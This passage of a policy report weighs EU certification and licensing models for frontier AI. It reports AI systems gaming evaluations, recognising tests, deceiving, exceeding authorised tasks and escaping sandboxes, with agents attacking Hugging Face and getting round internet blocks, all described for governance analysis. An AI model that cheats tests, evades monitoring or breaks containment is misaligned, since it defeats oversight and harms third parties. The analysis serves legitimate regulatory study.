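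An AI scheme would probably run into the same dispute, because most frontier developers are American and many of their strongest rivals are Chinese. If the scheme tested only the model, some governments would say it ignored the main danger. If it also judged the developer's home country, it could stall as the cloud scheme did.

### The proposed revision

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act. Its proposal, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), would by default give ENISA 12 months after a request to draft a scheme, as Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* explains. Some accounts describe the 12 months as a deadline for the whole scheme. If the deadline covers only ENISA's draft, it would not have prevented the longest delay with EUCC.

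Certification would remain voluntary. A company could certify its security as a whole, rather than one product at a time, and use the certificate to show that it complies with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important organisations. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) adds that the public would get more information about certification schemes being prepared. ENISA would also get a Board of Appeal to handle disputes, including those over certification.

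The most controversial part, which lies outside certification, would let the Commission declare that a foreign country raises cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. These suppliers would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and their customers might have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that several member states questioned whether the EU has the power to do this, because national security is a national responsibility. Member states also want a larger role in certification. In April 2026, 19 governments, including those of Germany, France and Italy, called for more national control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *ЕС хвърля 52 милиона евро срещу тези престъпници*.

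The Council published a progress report on 22 May, and Ireland took over the negotiations in July. According to Mondaq at the time, a political agreement was possible before the end of 2026.

### What a certificate is worth under the AI Act

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate under one of the EU's cybersecurity schemes, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. A company selling software that sorts job applications could use such a certificate to show that the software resists tampering. It would still have to show that the software is accurate, that its training data is suitable and that people can oversee it.

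The presumption has little practical value so far. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements include protection against attackers who corrupt the training data or design inputs that make the system fail, and EUCC has no specific tests for these attacks. The schemes Malatras lists as in preparation in 2025 cover cloud services, 5G equipment, digital identity wallets and managed security services, but not AI models. An AI scheme could start from the baseline security requirements for AI that the European standards organisation ETSI published in 2025.

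Article 42 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't help the developer of a frontier model show that it has met its duties under Article 55. Lawmakers could extend the presumption to the duty to secure the model and its hardware. They should not let a cybersecurity certificate create a presumption for the other duties, because a developer may protect its model's weights well while the model gives customers detailed help with cyberattacks.

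### The case for certifying frontier AI this way

ENISA's design would spread the testing of frontier models across several laboratories, so no single agency would have to recruit everybody who can do it. The European Commission found that ENISA itself struggled to fill specialised posts, and an AI agency would have to compete with the developers' salaries. A laboratory in Grenoble could specialise in protecting model weights and one in Munich in cyber capabilities. ENISA, or a similar body for AI, would still need enough experts to write good schemes.

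The three levels would also let the EU demand more testing where the danger is greater. A review of documents may be enough for a small model that answers questions about train times. The high level looks appropriate for the weights of a frontier model, which foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal, because it requires penetration testing to check resistance to well-resourced attackers. The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, but it doesn't define different depths of outside testing.

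The Commission can revise a scheme without new legislation from Parliament and the Council. It amended EUCC in December 2024, less than eleven months after adopting it, mainly to update the standards. The change was small and, unlike the cloud scheme, drew little political interest. Still, an AI scheme could keep its general requirements stable and put the tests in technical annexes that experts update more often.

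A good first scheme would cover the environments where developers test their models. The Cybersecurity Act applies to services and processes as well as products, and its security objectives include limiting authorised "persons, programs or machines" to what their access rights allow and recording who or what has used which data. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment with inadequate barriers. A certifier could check such barriers before a developer tests a dangerous model, including by letting a capable agent try to escape into a second, isolated network. This proposal is an inference from the Act, but it fits the Act's purpose much better than certifying that a model is safe in general.

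The Common Criteria's scoring of attacks might also work for a model's safeguards. Today a developer can report that testers failed to break the safeguards without saying how hard they tried. A common scale would show whether the safeguards had withstood an amateur for an afternoon or several experts for three months. The score would need frequent review, because once an expert publishes a successful prompt, an amateur can copy it in seconds. The scheme could therefore require developers to accept and assess reports of such prompts, as holders of EUCC certificates do with software weaknesses.

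Certification would need to be a legal requirement, because a voluntary certificate appeals most to developers that expect to pass, and those with weak safeguards could choose not to apply. The Cybersecurity Act allows other laws to make certification compulsory, so the AI Act could require certificates for a few things, such as the security of weights, without requiring a licence for the whole model.

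### Regulatory markets and outside auditors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private organisations do more than apply public tests. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would develop their own rules and methods and compete to make them cheaper and more effective. The government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

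ENISA's design gives private bodies much less freedom than Hadfield and Clark's, because the public scheme sets both the requirements and the methods. Laboratories compete mainly on price, speed and skill. Hadfield and Clark's version could produce better methods, since nobody yet knows the best way to examine a frontier model, and several competing approaches may find more problems than a single official list of methods would.

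But the government has to be able to tell which regulators are doing well. It could do this for self-driving cars by comparing accidents per million kilometres. When the risk is that a model helps someone cause a catastrophe, however, a careless regulator and a careful one may both have a perfect record until the catastrophe happens. Competition would then favour whichever regulator is cheapest or most agreeable. Until there is a better measure of results, publicly written test methods look safer, even if they improve more slowly.

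Governments and companies have nonetheless been moving towards outside examination. US initiatives in 2026 include Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors. A registry can help authorities identify auditors and collect complaints about them. It doesn't guarantee a good audit unless somebody also sets standards and checks the auditors' work, as accreditation bodies and national authorities do under the Cybersecurity Act.

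In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see how it trains and contains a model, which a testing laboratory that receives only the finished product can't. That is an advantage after the incidents of the summer. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can presumably ask the evaluators to leave. EU accreditation could give evaluators common rules on what they may see, how they work and what they must tell the authorities.

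### When the company picks and pays its examiner

A company that applies for a certificate chooses the certifier and pays its fee. A certifier with a reputation for being strict may lose customers to an easier one, even if no one asks it to change a result. To counter this, the Cybersecurity Act requires certifiers to be independent of the companies they assess and bars them from selling those companies consultancy. The pay of their managers and assessors must not depend on the number or results of assessments. But the certifier itself still earns more if more companies choose it.

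The same business can even test a product and certify it. Applus+ Laboratories' *First EUCC certificate as Certification Body* announces a certificate dated 30 June 2026, at the substantial level, for wireless equipment from the Chinese company H3C. Applus+ was both the testing laboratory and the certification body. There is no sign that it did either job badly, but the review of the laboratory's work would offer more protection if another organisation carried it out.

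At the "high" assurance level, a public authority must at least approve or delegate the decision to issue a certificate, but a private company can do the issuing. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists high-level certificates that TrustCB, a private Dutch certifier, issued for NXP chips evaluated by SGS Brightsight, another private company.

A certifier working under EU law once missed a serious fraud. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which the company paid, had approved its quality system for years. TÜV had announced its visits in advance and not tested the implants themselves, which EU law didn't generally require. The company deceived TÜV, so the certifier wasn't simply pleasing its customer, but the arrangement made the deception easy. EU law now requires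 certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, provides better evidence on payment. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

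The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a model's behaviour. Even so, the EU could copy the whole arrangement for frontier AI at little cost. Developers would pay a set fee into a fund, a public body would assign an accredited evaluator, and a different evaluator would repeat part of the work.

Independent assignment matters more for AI than for smart cards because an evaluator that specialises in frontier models has perhaps ten possible clients, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income. It may also need the same developers' cooperation for its research. Random assignment would be harder if only two or three evaluators could do a particular test, and some of their staff may have worked for the developer being tested. In those cases a public laboratory, such as the UK's AI Security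 Institute, would be a safer choice.

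## Can tests before release show that a frontier model is safe?

Even an independent examiner's approval is only useful if the tests behind it are good. Medicines, chemicals and security products all have established tests, and regulators know roughly what a pass means. Developers also test frontier models extensively, but the results are harder to interpret. Some of the tests are also dangerous to run, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

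### What a pass means in other fields

Before a large drug trial starts, the company names a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the trial succeeds, such as how many patients die within two years. A computer assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. The groups should be alike in everything else, so if their results differ, either the drug or chance caused the difference, and statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce such a difference. The company has to choose the endpoint in advance because a useless drug tested on 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one of them, at the usual 5% significance level.

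Toxicity tests rely more on convention. In the standard 90-day study, a laboratory gives groups of at least 20 rats different daily doses of a chemical and looks for the highest dose that does no harm. Regulators often divide that dose by 100 to get a safe level for people. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Both factors are familiar from decades of use, but neither is a measurement.

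Common Criteria evaluations are closest to AI testing because they deal with deliberate attacks. A pass means only that skilled people with a stated amount of time, knowledge and equipment tried to break the product and failed.

In all these fields, the product can't react to the test. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may feel better for that reason alone, so many trials hide who gets what. A frontier model may itself behave differently if it detects a test, so evaluators may have to disguise the test.

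### What approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful academic case against copying drug approval. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and an expert on the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly for four reasons, each concerning something that drug regulators can mostly take for granted. The paper predates the incidents of 2026, so applying it to them is an inference.

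An authority has to know what product it is approving. A drug is a specific substance at a specific dose, but an AI product could be the model alone, the model with its safeguards, or the whole service with its tools. Test results can depend heavily on which of these is tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in one test, a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

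Approval also depends on regulators knowing what harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell think AI involves "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can put a sensible probability on the outcomes. A drug trial may miss a rare liver failure, but the company knows to test the liver. In early 2026, hardly anyone would have thought to test whether agents would leave each other messages in a store of software packages.

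A trial mainly measures what a drug does to the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI risks may spread beyond the original user. Antibiotics have a similar problem, since resistant bacteria infect people who never took the drug. OpenAI found that some of its agents adopted goals from other agents, which a test of one agent alone would not have revealed.

Finally, a drug company controls its product until it leaves the factory and remains responsible for it afterwards. In AI, one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may connect it to a bank's computers. Any of them can make the model more dangerous, and the company applying for approval may not know what the others will do.

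Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and better evaluation methods. The product definition looks the easiest to fix, because a licence could name the exact version, safeguards and tools. Making one company responsible is also feasible if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Uncertainty about harms will be harder to reduce, because a more precise test for a known danger doesn't reveal an unknown one.

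The same argument can also support stricter control. If nobody can test frontier models well enough, applying the burden of proof from EU medicines law would keep them off the market. Supporters of licensing might accept this for the most dangerous models, but they should call it a ban that lasts until the tests are adequate.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate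 depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

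Drug trials have a similar problem when a patient starts taking another medicine halfway through. Statisticians can count that patient as a failure, use the result anyway or leave the patient out, and they are supposed to choose before they see the data. METR also had a usual rule, but a fixed rule doesn't settle what the result means, because a model that breaks into its own test has failed the task while showing a real and rather worrying skill. If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under either of the other two.

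METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a reasonable expert judgement but would be a weak basis for a licence. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

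### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. A good result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it behaved well because it recognised the test, and we can't determine which by running more tests of the same kind.

METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

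Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During the Hugging Face attack, many agents already had the correct answer to their task but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. An authority therefore can't assume that a model will behave a bit worse in real use than in tests.

Limited real use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Drug companies also test drugs on small groups of people before larger ones, but they need permission for each trial, whereas OpenAI decided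 for itself when to continue.

### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a numerical safety target for AI, similar to aviation's. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tester would then calculate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, without needing to see inside the model. The system would get a certificate only if that limit was no higher than the authority's figure. This would separate the political choice from the measurement, and the authority would have to make its choice in public before seeing the results.

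One example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a camera to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance to simulate glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the shape of the curve gives the probability of an error, even one too rare to appear in the sample. The tester repeats this for many randomly chosen pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

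To calculate the margin, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of pictures needed is

n = ln(1/α) / 2t²,

where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance that the true rate lies above it. For 99% confidence and a margin of one in a thousand, the tester needs about 2.3 million pictures. But Levy and Perl's example uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If the limit were one in a billion per picture, the margin could be no larger than that, and the formula would require about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures. Simply counting errors would be cheaper at this level, but the tester would still need about 4.6 billion independent trials without a single failure.

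The method also has a problem with language models. When testers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, which suggests that the method can be useful even when it can't certify anything. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs in such cases. For a frontier model, that might mean certifying how often it gives a nurse the wrong dose when she words the same question differently.

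The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range. These risks are the main reasons for licensing frontier models, so this method could support a licence for a narrow use but not justify releasing a general-purpose model.

A safety case could use less tidy evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might argue that its model can't do serious harm because testers found no dangerous skill, the safeguards withstood a month of attacks, and monitoring would catch what they missed. An authority could then challenge the weakest step, which is harder to do with unrelated scores. The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice already contains some of this reasoning. But a safety case can't make up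 for poor evidence, and if the model recognised the tests, the finding that it has no dangerous skill may be wrong.

### When tests did stop a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

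Tests before release can find problems serious enough to stop a commercial launch, even though models may recognise that they are being tested. But the failures that led OpenAI to pause GPT-6.1 Astra were fairly ordinary. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Tests can measure both, at least roughly. The pause is much weaker evidence that tests would find a rare failure with catastrophic results.

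OpenAI judged its own evidence, as it had with the first Astra model, and a company under more financial pressure could have released the model despite the same results. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as meant for complex professional work such as financial models. OpenAI did not need any public authority to agree that the earlier problems were solved.

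### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for the test to find out what the models could do. Most of the attack came from agents running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But during training in May, some had already found ways to get online and exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

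In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for help with the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

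OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. It had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but wasn't running it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

A licence to sell would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI would never have sought one for a research model. A law requiring more tests before release could even increase the danger, because testers often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

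OpenAI has since tightened its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Bloomberg says the company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

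### How other fields control experiments

A drug company submits one application to run a clinical trial in the EU, even if the trial takes place in several countries. One country leads the scientific assessment. Each country checks matters such as consent and insurance, and its ethics committee can block the trial there. This takes about two months, plus any time the company needs to answer questions. Once the trial is running, the company has seven days to report any suspected reaction to the drug that is unexpected and either fatal or life-threatening, and the authorities can suspend the trial.

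A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a trial is safe. In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at a dose 500 times lower than the one that had seemed safe in animals. All six became critically ill within hours. The British regulator had approved the trial, including a plan to dose the men about ten minutes apart, so the last man got the drug before the effects on the first were clear. EMA now advises companies to dose one person first and wait before dosing the next.

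To get a permit to fly a prototype, a manufacturer must show that the aircraft can fly safely under specified conditions, which may restrict where it flies, who is on board and how fast it goes. EASA approves the conditions if they concern the safety of the design, and the national authority usually issues the permit. An aircraft that is far from ready for passengers can therefore fly, as long as the restrictions protect people on the ground.

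REACH has looser rules for research. A company that uses less than a tonne of a chemical a year for scientific research under controlled conditions doesn't have to register it. For larger amounts used in developing a product or process, a company can get a five-year exemption by notifying ECHA, and it can usually start after two weeks. ECHA may require the company to have trained staff handle the chemical under controlled conditions and to collect what is left over. It can also forbid the company from supplying the chemical to the public.

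The EU's rules on genetically modified microorganisms may be an even better precedent, because the main worry with these organisms, as with frontier models, is that they escape. The rules, which none of the four agencies runs, divide laboratory work into four risk classes, each with its own containment measures. A laboratory needs a national authority's consent before it starts work in the two most dangerous classes.

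### A permit for AI experiments

An AI version could combine these approaches by requiring developers to notify an authority of ordinary research on capable models, much as under REACH, and to get a permit for the most dangerous work. That work would include the largest training runs, tests of dangerous skills with safeguards removed, and perhaps giving employees a new agent that can act on the company's network.

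This permit could follow the training approval in Salvador's *Certified Safe*. The developer would submit a description of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would progress, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would write the requirements for release. Salvador wants regulation to start early in development because developers could evade the system, for example through unauthorised use inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly suggests that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

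The permit should not rely too heavily on an inspection of the test environment. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that failed, and an inspector would probably have approved it too, because the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Since a model may escape despite an inspection, the permit should require monitoring from the start and a named person who can stop the test at any hour. The TGN1412 trial suggests that the permit should also require testers to start with a few agents for a short time and check what they did before running hundreds.

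Developers already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI has introduced an evaluation of alignment (how well a model keeps to its users' intentions), and the results can block a model from internal use. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it assesses systemic risks under the AI Act, covers models used internally only in some cases, as well as those it has released.

A permit system would slow some safety research, because researchers need to study dangerous models with their safeguards removed. A light notification requirement would keep the burden small for most researchers. Companies would object more strongly to telling an authority about unreleased models, although drug companies already tell authorities about every trial they run in the EU.

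The EU would also have trouble applying such rules to laboratories in California. Medicines law partly solves this problem by requiring a company that uses foreign trials in an EU application to confirm that they met equivalent ethical standards. An AI law could likewise require a developer to have trained and tested its model under conditions equivalent to those of an EU permit. To cover a model that never goes on sale, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the EU would have to make safe testing a condition for selling the developer's other models.

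## Can an authorisation procedure keep pace with new and updated models?

A common objection to licensing frontier AI is that the models change too fast. A developer may finish a better model before the authority has assessed the last one, and developers also keep updating the models already on sale. The EU's agencies face milder versions of both problems.

### Deadlines and real durations

Legal deadlines make the EU's procedures look faster than they are, partly because they leave out clock stops.

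| Decision | Legal deadline | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for a large aeroplane | None for EASA, but an application is normally valid for five years | Boeing 787: almost 8½ years from application. Airbus A350: 15 months from first flight |
| Marketing authorisation for a medicine | 277 days, without clock stops | 421 days on average in 2025, with clock stops |
| REACH authorisation | 10 months for the committees' draft opinions and 3 for the Commission's draft decision; none for the vote | Lead chromates: about 34 months |
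| Preparing a certification scheme | None at present; the proposed new Cybersecurity Act would give ENISA 12 months for its draft | EUCC: 57 months |
| A single EUCC certificate | None at EU level | Usually several months, sometimes over a year |

The figure for medicines is the most reliable because it is an average. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* gives an average of 421 days from the start of the assessment to the Commission's decision, down from 434 in 2024. Medicines under accelerated assessment took 209 days. According to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*, the average clock stop lasted 159 days. If both averages cover roughly the same medicines, the authorities needed about 262 days excluding the clock stop, slightly less than the law allows.

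Most of the other figures come from single cases. Boeing spent much of its 8½ years designing and building the 787, so the A350's 15 months of flight tests are a fairer comparison with a finished AI model. The lead chromates application was unusually contentious. EUCC's 57 months differ from the other figures because the EU has to write a scheme only once, but nobody can get a certificate until the scheme exists.

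The 2026 medicines reform will help a little. The political deal behind it lowers the legal maximum to 226 days, according to a summary by Chambers, a legal directory. The summary describes EMA's share as "without a clock stop", so clock stops are presumably still extra. If they stay as long as in 2025, a medicine could still take 385 days.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in mid-2026. Seven weeks is 49 days, so the assessment periods compare as follows:

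- EMA's present limit: 210 / 49 ≈ 4.3 stays at the top
- EMA's future limit: 180 / 49 ≈ 3.7 stays
- the average medicine in 2025, including the Commission's decision: 421 / 49 ≈ 8.6 stays

Individual developers also release models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. A 210-day assessment starting that day would have ended on 22 June 2026. By then Anthropic had also released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

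Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about eight points in 210 days. Customers would notice a gain of that size, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

But models become obsolete more slowly than the number of changes at the top suggests, because most customers don't need the best model. Some of the 17 changes may also be noise, since Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, with error ranges more than ten points wide.

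The assessment can also start before the model is ready. A developer could apply during training and hand over results as they come in, as vaccine makers did in 2020. However, Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* describes how drug companies applied with very early data and then asked for long pauses to complete it. AI developers in a hurry would be tempted to do the same. A model can also change a great deal in the last weeks of training, which limits the value of early results.

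Seven weeks is the pace at which companies release models when nobody makes them wait, but this pace can change. In 2026, some companies waited voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, took 50 days to release a successor after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under a licensing system, developers would probably release fewer models, with bigger improvements in each.

Open models are a harder problem for a slow authority. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A 210-day assessment takes almost seven months, so Europeans might be able to download an equally capable open model from abroad while the authority is still assessing the closed one.

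### When a changed product needs a new decision

How often a developer would have to wait depends on which changes count as a new product. In medicines law, most don't. A company that changes an authorised medicine makes a variation, and the procedure depends on how much the change could affect the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy:

- **Type IA** covers trivial changes, such as a new company address. The company makes the change and reports it afterwards.
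- **Type IB** covers other minor changes. The company notifies the authority and can go ahead if it hears no objection within 30 days. A change that fits no listed category normally falls into this class.
- **Type II** covers major changes. The authority assesses them, usually in 60 days, or 90 for a new indication, plus clock stops.
- **Extensions** cover changes such as a new strength or a switch from tablets to injections. The CHMP assesses them much like new medicines.

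Changes to authorised medicines are a large part of EMA's work. EMA reports that in 2025 the CHMP recommended 89 new uses for existing medicines, compared with 104 new medicines. The EU revised the rules for such changes, known as variations, in January 2025 to make the procedures quicker.

A drug company that discovers a danger can restrict the use of its medicine straight away, and the authority has 24 hours to object. AI would need a similar rule, because a developer that learns of a new way around its safeguards should be able to block it within hours.

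Aviation law calls a change minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as the aircraft's weight, strength or reliability. All other changes are major, but the manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if EASA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. The United States has similar rules, and Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as a change to a design first certified in 1967. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and this contributed to both MAX crashes. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and the officials assessing the aircraft didn't fully understand the change. AI developers also tend to improve their models in many small steps, so an authority that looked only at the latest step could make the same mistake.

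REACH is less strict. Companies register the substance itself, so a new use doesn't require a new registration. The company has to update its dossier, usually within three to twelve months depending on the change, and can keep selling the substance in the meantime.

Under EUCC, the certificate holder sends the certifier an analysis of how a change affects security. If the effect is minor, the certifier extends the certificate to the new version, but if it is major, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again. The certifier can also approve a company's patching process in advance, so that urgent fixes don't have to wait for an evaluation. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years even if the product stays the same, because attackers get better.

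### One model or many?

This question also arises under the AI Act, because its duties apply to each model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model very broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it acquires its general abilities. Everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as developing the same model. Several releases with different names could therefore legally be one model.

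This works reasonably well under the present Act, which requires developers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, but it would be a serious loophole in a licensing law. A developer could get approval for a fairly harmless first version and then train it for another year to break into computer networks, without needing a second approval.

The guidelines use a different test when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

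The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to that criterion. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The criterion is more than 33 times that share. Yet the research also covered other techniques, and most of the low-compute improvements it examined raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply, sometimes by accident.

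In the Commission's defence, a much lower limit could turn thousands of small companies and hobbyists into regulated providers. Williams and colleagues expect that the original developers will have to prevent some dangerous modifications themselves, for example by restricting what customers can change. They would regulate companies that modify models only if those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

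### Three changes under the medicines rules

Applying the medicines classes to AI is an inference, but it shows how differently the two laws treat the same change. Suppose an authority has approved a model as an office assistant, and the developer or a customer then makes one of these changes:

| Change | Closest class for a medicine | Does another company that makes it become a provider under the guidelines? |
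|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation) | IB if it changes only the tone; II if it affects the safeguards | Normally no, since it uses no training compute |
| Further fine-tuning | II, or an extension if it adds a dangerous capability | Normally only above a third of the original compute |
| Access to a new tool, such as a company's internal network | II, as a new indication | Normally no, since it uses no training compute |

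An authority couldn't approve every new system prompt without review. Changing the prompt is often trivial, but OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could greatly reduce a model's tendency to break into computers.

Fine-tuning resembles a change in how a company makes a biological medicine (one produced by living cells). Such a change may alter the medicine in ways that a chemical analysis doesn't detect, so the company has to compare the medicine from before and after the change. A developer could similarly run all the original safety tests on both versions of the model. If the results were much the same, the authority could decide quickly.

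Compute is the least useful guide when a model is given new tools. Its weights stay the same, but a model that could only write about a company's network can now change it. The authority would have to weigh the risks again, as the CHMP does when a company wants to sell an existing drug for a new disease.

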